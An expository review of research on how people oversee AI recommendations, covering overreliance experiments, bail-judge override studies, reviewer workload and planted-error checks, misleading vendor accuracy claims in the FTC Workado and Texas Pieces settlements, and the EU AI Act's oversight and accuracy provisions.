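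The main early evidence for having people answer before they see the recommendation comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several kinds of cognitive forcing. Some people had to answer first, some had to wait for the recommendation, and some could choose whether to see it. Spillner and colleagues report that answering first reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation with the recommendation did, and lowered reported trust. They also describe an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first.

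Spillner and colleagues found the opposite in their student-dropout experiment, published in March 2026. The AI was wrong about four of the fifteen students. The odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 58% higher for the 146 people who answered first than for the 152 who saw the AI's answer from the start. For example, if 50% of the second group accepted a wrong recommendation, about 61% of the first group would. After the AI stopped working, the physicians who classified heart sounds also did worse if they had answered first.

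The comparison group may explain the disagreement. The people in the 2021 experiment who saw the recommendation from the start also saw an explanation, and explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. Answering first may have looked good because it was compared with a poor alternative. But in the student experiment, answering first increased overreliance both with and without explanations, so the comparison group can't fully explain the disagreement.

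Another possibility is that people who have just struggled with a case know how unsure they are, and treat the AI's disagreement as a correction. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already spent time on a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. Experts such as the veterinary radiologists may be surer of their first answers and so defend them. However, participants' ratings of their own knowledge did not significantly change the effect in the student experiment. The result also rests on only four wrong recommendations, and might have been different with four other students.

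Some studies that favour having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation measured accuracy rather than overreliance. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, agreeing with it more often raises both, so findings of higher accuracy and of higher overreliance could come from the same change in behaviour.

### Looking for support

People also tend to favour information that supports what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this in people who judged a language model's answers and knew it was usually but not always right. In the first of two studies, 192 participants answered difficult questions. The model, a version of GPT-4, got 75% of these questions right. Participants recorded how likely they thought each answer was before and after interacting with the model. Half also read the model's arguments for both possible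 answers before conversing freely with it.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. When only a quarter of the model's answers are wrong, an 8 percentage point gain in accuracy on those questions would raise overall accuracy by only 2 points, and a loss of about 2.7 points on the other questions would cancel it.

In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and could check them online. Half also received the model's guidance on researching its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Extra time for checking may therefore help little if people use it to find support for the answer they have already read.

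Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. They conclude that the participants probably did well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. Someone who answers the questions they know and otherwise defers to the model can outperform both without spotting a flaw in its reasoning. This advantage shrinks as models cover more of what people know.

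Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation leaves a record of what they would have decided alone, even if it doesn't prevent errors. Spillner and colleagues suggest using this two-step procedure to study how people and the AI complement each other, then perhaps switching to one step for everyday work.

### Permission to adjust

Reviewers may be more willing to use an algorithm if they have some control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between an imperfect algorithm's forecasts and their own. People chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly, and they forecast more accurately as a result.

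Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can improve accuracy even if the adjustments are useless, because more people may then use the algorithm. In an invented example, the algorithm's forecasts typically miss by 20 points and people's own forecasts by 30. If people can't change the algorithm's forecasts, 40% choose to use it. If they can change each forecast by 5 points, 70% do. Assume their changes are unrelated to the algorithm's errors. The squares of the error and the adjustment then add up, so an adjusted forecast typically misses by √(20² + 5²) = 20.6 points.

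| Rule | Share using the algorithm | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 40% | 0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 900 = 700 | 26.5 |
| Changes of 5 points | 70% | 0.7 × 425 + 0.3 × 900 = 567.5 | 23.8 |

The adjustments make the algorithm's forecasts slightly worse, but far fewer people abandon the algorithm when they can make them. If the employer could require everyone to use the algorithm, the adjustments would only raise the typical error, from 20 to 20.6. Letting people adjust the forecasts therefore helps when they would otherwise refuse to use the algorithm, or when they have relevant information that it doesn't use.

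For a yes-or-no decision, a limit on adjustments restricts overrides to borderline cases. Suppose the student-support officer may change the algorithm's estimate of a student's dropout risk by at most 5 percentage points. The officer can then reverse a prediction only if the estimate is between 45% and 55%. If the estimates are well calibrated, a needless reversal lowers the chance of being right by at most 10 points, from 55% to 45%. But the officer also can't act on decisive information that the algorithm lacks. If the algorithm gives a student a 10% chance of dropping out and the officer knows that the student has just accepted a job abroad, the officer can raise the estimate only to 15%, which leaves the wrong prediction in place.

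### Dividing the cases

An employer can also let the AI decide some cases by itself. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to choose which ones and tested it on fact-checking. They first measure V(x), the share of statements people judge correctly when an AI tells them that the probability of the statement being true is x. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, the AI alone is right in a share of cases equal to x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The employer should let the AI decide wherever that share is higher than V(x), and give the other cases to people.

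To estimate V(x), the researchers had 1,501 Americans each judge thirty statements that other people had written from Wikipedia pages. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers had adjusted its probabilities to be well calibrated. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and had a chance of winning $20 more. After judging each statement, they learned whether it was true.

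Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but the two did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, which is uninformative, people were right about 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI, although they could see its probability and could have copied it.

About 2,000 new participants then judged statements under five arrangements. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided, which count as zero seconds.

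| Arrangement | Right decisions | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 |

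The last arrangement was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's probability for every statement, and it took less than half the time. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people contributed something. But showing them the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so the probability is of little help when the AI is unsure.

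If the AI decides the cases it is confident about, nobody catches its errors in them. Letting it decide was still the right choice in this experiment, because people would have introduced more errors than they fixed. But it could be disastrous if the AI's probabilities stopped being well calibrated, as might happen after a faulty update, because the AI could then be wrong in many of the cases nobody checks. An employer would need to keep checking a sample of them.

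### Why people underused the AI

Participants put in less effort when they could see the AI's probability. Time, web searches and use of outside sources fell by about 8% to 11% compared with working without it. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave a probability of 50%. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lower effort had almost no effect overall on the quality of people's own information, though it reduced their unaided accuracy by about 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false.

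Participants' overconfidence in their own information reduced their accuracy more than their neglect of the AI did. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Weighing all the information perfectly would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 2.2 points. Correcting only their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the AI by 0.1. Telling people more about how good the AI is would therefore have addressed the smaller problem.

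Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly by itself. The best arrangement would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but they would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people made every decision after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

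That comparison had no participants, so it relies on the assumption that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's supposed errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that share holds generally, the model's real error rate was closer to 5% than to 14%.

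### Radiologists

The fact-checkers were laypeople, and experts might know better when to override an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI didn't have, or both. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not.

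The researchers attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. Unless someone can correct these mistakes, the best arrangement gives most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help.

The fact-checking paper compares radiologists and fact-checkers using a formula in which a person multiplies the log-odds from each source by a weight. If the sources are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, each weight should be 1. Radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own information 0.87. Fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and their own information 1.6.

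| | Ideal | Radiologists | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 80% probability from the AI counts as | 80% | 59% | 75% |
| An 80% probability from one's own information counts as | 80% | 77% | 90% |

Both groups underused the AI, but for different reasons. The radiologists judged their own information fairly accurately but discounted the AI heavily, while the fact-checkers took the AI nearly at face value but overrated their own judgment. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might help the radiologists, whereas the fact-checkers would probably benefit more from learning their own scores. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may generally know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, but two groups doing different tasks are too few to establish that.

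### Judges

The best evidence on overrides outside the laboratory comes from bail hearings in a large American city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The law allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores both risks from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention, but judges often override its recommendation.

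A judge may override the algorithm just because they are stricter or more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rates least risky would have done so, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. This let Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes from the records of judges who released more people. Without these estimates, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

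Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made override decisions no better than random.

The better and worse judges had similar experience and demographics, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant, released before trial, was arrested for a serious violent crime.

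A court could reduce misconduct by following the algorithm in every case, but it would lose the contribution of its best judges. It could let only those judges override the algorithm, if it could identify them. Their override rates would not identify them, and a fair comparison would require many cases and the kind of statistical analysis that Angelova and colleagues did. The results also cover only the risks that the law allows judges to consider. Someone who thinks a particular defendant should be free for other reasons might accept a higher rate of missed court dates.

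### Who answers for the decision

A recommendation can change a decision by protecting the decision-maker from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm can point to its recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received explicit recommendations for some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with the idea that recommendations reduce the repercussions of mistakes for judges, though the pattern alone can't show what the judges were thinking.

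Greater scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The election probably made judges more cautious without making them better at predicting risk, because voters may notice when a released defendant commits a crime but rarely notice when a defendant is jailed needlessly.

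Employers face a similar problem if they review how often staff override an AI instead of whether the overrides were right. In the image-sorting experiment, expecting such a review made people less accurate.

Asking reviewers to explain overrides but not approvals can also push them towards approving, which becomes the easier choice, especially for someone who is tired. In the city studied by Angelova and colleagues, officials who prepared the risk reports needed a supervisor's permission to recommend departing from the algorithm. They made such recommendations in about 8% of cases, nearly always for detention. The study didn't test whether the permission rule improved these recommendations, or how often officials would have made them without it.

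### Auditing approvals as well as overrides

An audit that covers only overrides misses the errors that reviewers let through. Suppose a reviewer overrides 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and an auditor finds that 20 of the overrides were right and 30 were wrong. The review has lowered accuracy, but the auditor still doesn't know how many errors the reviewer missed. If the auditor checks a random 100 of the 950 approved recommendations and finds three errors, the reviewer probably missed around 28 errors in total, compared with the 20 they caught.

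That estimate is rough, because three errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with anywhere from about 6 to 80 errors among the 950. A single reviewer's record may therefore be too short to judge them fairly, but an employer can pool many reviewers' records to learn which kinds of case reviewers get wrong.

Auditors can also notice a failing system when individual reviewers don't, because someone with all the records can see when disagreements become more common. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a system designer watches for changes in performance across many cases, and a compliance officer can require retraining. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real power to do so.

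### Too much to review

Reviewers also need enough time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop study in which groups of computer scientists and psychologists supervised an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks, or on places where they understood the AI's weaknesses. The study recorded their experiences but didn't measure whether those approaches caught more errors.

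The workload can be much heavier with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and may edit files, send messages or spend money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. For example, if proper checking takes two minutes per action, one person can review 30 actions an hour. When agents request more approvals than that, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also proposes that automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo, while a person reviews irreversible, unfamiliar or low-confidence ones. The fact-checking experiment supports dividing cases by confidence, but it provides little evidence for dividing them by risk because it treated every error as equally bad.

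### Proposals for supervising agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI weakens the skills and attention that supervision requires. It draws on earlier research to propose many measures, but doesn't test them together. One measure is for people to record their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation. Results on answering first conflict, so the benefit is uncertain even for single decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do this for hundreds of small steps. It seems more practical for a few important actions. For those, the system could also show a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", so that approving, and not only overriding, would require thought.

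Other proposals would change the job itself. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these measures don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

One suggestion is to watch for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. But reviewers may speed up because they have become more skilled, and override less because the AI has improved. Employers could also misuse the data to judge staff performance, and reviewers who know they are being timed may just wait before they click.

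A planted error gives clearer evidence because the employer knows the right answer. Both Mitchell and colleagues and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* propose adding known mistakes to the work under review and recording how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) applies the same method to research, with 36 errors planted in an AI-written paper. Machine-learning researchers have an hour to find the errors using the paper and its code, and some also have an AI auditing tool.

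Planted errors measure attention well only if they resemble the system's real mistakes, since reviewers may catch crude errors and still miss subtle ones. Many are needed, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The employer also has to record how many correct recommendations each reviewer overrides, since a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting almost everything.

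Few studies have yet examined how people supervise agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on human oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. An employer could test some of these measures by introducing breaks or workload limits for a random half of its reviewers and checking the same random sample of decisions from both halves.

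## Whether a stated accuracy can be believed

An employer deciding how closely staff should review an AI's output usually learns the AI's accuracy from the company selling it. That company benefits from stating a high figure, which helps sell the product and can also make reviewers accept more of its output. The speed-dating experiment suggests that a seller whose tool is 60% accurate would gain little from claiming 70% and much more from claiming 90%.

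### Claims that cost nothing

Suppose four companies sell similar tools that are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate, and buyers pay more for accuracy. If nobody can check the figures, all four companies will claim 90%. Economists call such a claim cheap talk, because it costs the same whether it is true or false. Buyers who realise this will ignore the figure and pay every company the price of a 75% accurate tool, the average of the four. The best company then earns no more than the worst and has little reason to spend on improvement.

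Now suppose each company can publish an audit that it can't fake but may keep to itself. The company with 90% accuracy publishes, since buyers would otherwise treat it as average. The other three average 70%, so the one with 80% publishes too. The remaining two average 65%, so the one with 70% also publishes, and buyers can infer that the last company has 60%. Buyers therefore learn all four figures even if no law requires companies to publish them.

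The unravelling argument assumes that audits are cheap and that buyers infer the worst when a seller does not disclose an AI's accuracy. People may not be that sceptical. In the lie-detection experiment with game show transcripts, participants expected too much of a poor AI until they learned how good it was.

Punishment can also make a claim informative, if lying costs more than it earns:

Chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false claim

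If an exaggeration brings in $200,000 and regulators catch one offender in ten, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to make exaggerating unprofitable. A refund promise can make a stated accuracy believable without a regulator. Suppose a company promises $50 for every error, and a customer uses the tool on 1,000 cases whose outcomes become known. The promise costs the company $2,500 if its tool is 95% accurate and $10,000 if it is 80% accurate. If the customer pays $5,000 more for a tool with the promise, only a company with the more accurate tool gains by offering it.

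### Workado's 98% detector

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement with Workado, a company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis for public comment, attributes the failure to a mismatch between the academic text to which developers had fitted the underlying model and the marketing content that Workado's customers submitted. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, quotes the complaint's allegation that Workado neither built nor trained the model, and never tested whether it would be as accurate on customers' text.

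Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, compared the tool to a coin toss. But the FTC's analysis describes the 53% figure as the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model classified correctly. That is the model's sensitivity, and it doesn't measure how often the model wrongly flagged human writing. If the model flagged 5% of human texts, it would be right 74% of the time on an even mix of AI and human texts, and 91% of its flags would be correct. If it flagged 53% of them, its flags would be worthless. A teacher deciding whether to accuse a student of cheating would need to know the false-flag rate. Even if the model never flagged human writing, its accuracy on an even mix would be only 76.5%, well below the claimed 98%.

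Customers could easily have checked this claim by running ten AI-written texts through the detector. A detector that finds 53% of such texts would miss four or five of the ten on average, while one that finds 98% would miss four or more in only about one of every 33,000 such tests.

The FTC later approved the final order 3–0, on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about its detector's effectiveness when it makes the claim, and must keep that evidence. The proposed terms also required it to post a description of the evidence on its website within a day. Customers could then examine that description, although the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in May 2025 that standards for such evidence were still developing.

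The provisions in the FTC's analysis don't include a fine for the original claim. Breaking the final order can bring a fine of up to $53,088 per violation, so the financial penalty mainly deters a second false claim. Workado also had to email eligible customers about the settlement, which may have hurt it more than the threat of a fine. Mufarrige said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate sellers to reach customers, as happens to the best company in the example with four sellers.

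### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading content that an AI generates. Fierce Healthcare also lists a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is also one per 100,000.

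The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced that at least four major hospitals had been supplying patient data to software made by Pieces, and that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate". The announcement gives no tested error rate, so readers can't tell from it how far off the advertised rate was. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately.

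A claim that fewer than one in 100,000 outputs contain a severe error is hard to check. If someone examines n outputs and finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. Supporting the claim therefore takes around 300,000 outputs with no severe errors. At two minutes each, checking them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Daily use wouldn't quickly expose a false claim either. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a doctor who read 20 summaries a day would see a severe error about once every 50 working days, and might not recognise it.

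The number also depends on which errors count as severe and on what unit the 100,000 refers to. One error per 100,000 sentences, for example, would be one per 5,000 summaries if each summary had 20 sentences.

Under the settlement described in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024), Pieces agreed to disclose its metrics clearly, to disclose known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses, and to make no unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces could have an independent auditor substantiate its metrics instead of explaining them. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the National Law Review reports that the settlement imposed none.

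Pieces also agreed to ensure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products. This is harder than publishing a correct accuracy figure, because people in several experiments saw such a figure and still relied on the system badly.

### True figures that mislead

Sellers can also mislead reviewers with figures they have measured honestly. The test cases may be easier than the customer's, or more similar to the system's training data. A seller may also run several tests and advertise only the best result. If a system is 85% accurate and the seller tests it on ten sets of 100 cases, the best of the ten results will average about 90%.

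The choice of measure can also make a system look better than it is. Overall accuracy looks good when one answer is much more common, as with the program that declared everyone healthy. A rate of severe errors leaves out milder errors, which may still matter to a patient.

Even a well-chosen accuracy figure describes the system at the time of the test, and it can go out of date, as the 96% did in the heart-sound experiment. Gaube and colleagues list this kind of decline in accuracy, called model drift, among the risks that human oversight has to address.

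A system with high average accuracy can also work badly for one group. If an AI is right for 97% of 900 patients but only 60% of another 100, its overall accuracy is 93.3%. A doctor who is right 75% of the time in both groups, and knows only the AI's average, should follow the AI whenever they disagree. In the smaller group, the doctor would then make 40 errors instead of 25. Reviewers are unlikely to notice this from individual cases, and Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something to monitor over many decisions.

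### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act addresses several of these problems, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, which includes medical devices. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. They left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15 unchanged.

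Article 13, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions with:

- the accuracy it found in testing and that users can expect, including the metrics
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may change that accuracy
- any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned in advance
- the measures for human oversight
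- "when appropriate", performance for specific groups and information about the test data.

Article 15, in the European Commission's text, repeats the duty to declare accuracy and requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a minimum or a standard metric, and asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A provider could still choose a measure that makes its system look better. Recital 74, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, urges providers to avoid misleading statements, but recitals aren't binding.

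These instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and may never reach the reviewer. Article 14, in the Commission's text as of July 2026, deals more directly with the people who oversee the system. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

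Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since general warnings worked inconsistently in experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. An employer who gives staff 15 seconds per case can cause overreliance that the provider has little power to prevent. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) likewise criticises the lack of provisions on how organisations arrange oversight.

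Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may exempt police and border authorities. If each person confirms 30% of false matches, both will confirm 9% of them when their errors are independent, but 30% when they make the same errors.

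Regulators also need a way to tell whether oversight works. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), standards for testing this were still under development in April 2025. An inspector can quickly confirm that a system has a warning and a stop button, but needs an experiment to find out whether reviewers catch the system's errors.

The 2026 amendments also leave gaps. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can limit some requirements, including those in Articles 13 to 15, for products covered by safety laws that give equivalent protection. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

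### What a useful disclosure would contain

A disclosure that met every requirement of Article 13 could still leave a reviewer unsure when to override a recommendation. The table lists information that would help reviewers decide, along with the evidence on how people use it.

| Information | How it could help | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as a frequency ("9 out of 10") | Makes the figure easier to understand | Lai and Tan: removed most of the effect of a false 50% figure |
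| The reviewer's own score on similar cases | Shows who is more accurate | Yin and colleagues: people followed a better model more after seeing both scores |
| Typical failures | Shows which recommendations to check | Blanchard and colleagues: helped people catch errors in one experiment |
| Sensitivity, specificity and how common the condition is | Lets reviewers treat flags and all-clears differently | Schlicker and colleagues gave physicians the first two, without a comparison group |
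| Test cases, test date and results by group | Shows whether the figure applies to this case | Apparently untested |
| Who ran the test, and the penalty if the figure is false | Shows how far to discount the figure | Apparently untested |
| Accuracy of people using the system | Shows the employer whether review helps | Apparently untested |

Researchers could easily study whether people's reliance on a system depends on who tested its accuracy. They could show all reviewers the same accuracy figure, telling half that it came from the seller and the rest that it came from an independent auditor. If both groups relied on the system equally, reviewers would not be discounting sellers' claims on their own, and their protection would depend on rules about evidence.

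An employer can also run its own test of the current version of the system on its own patients or applicants. With 200 recent cases whose outcomes it knows, it could measure an accuracy near 90% to within about four percentage points. A group that made up a tenth of those cases would contribute only 20, so the margin for that group would be about 13 points. For small groups, the employer would need a larger test or would still depend on the seller's test.
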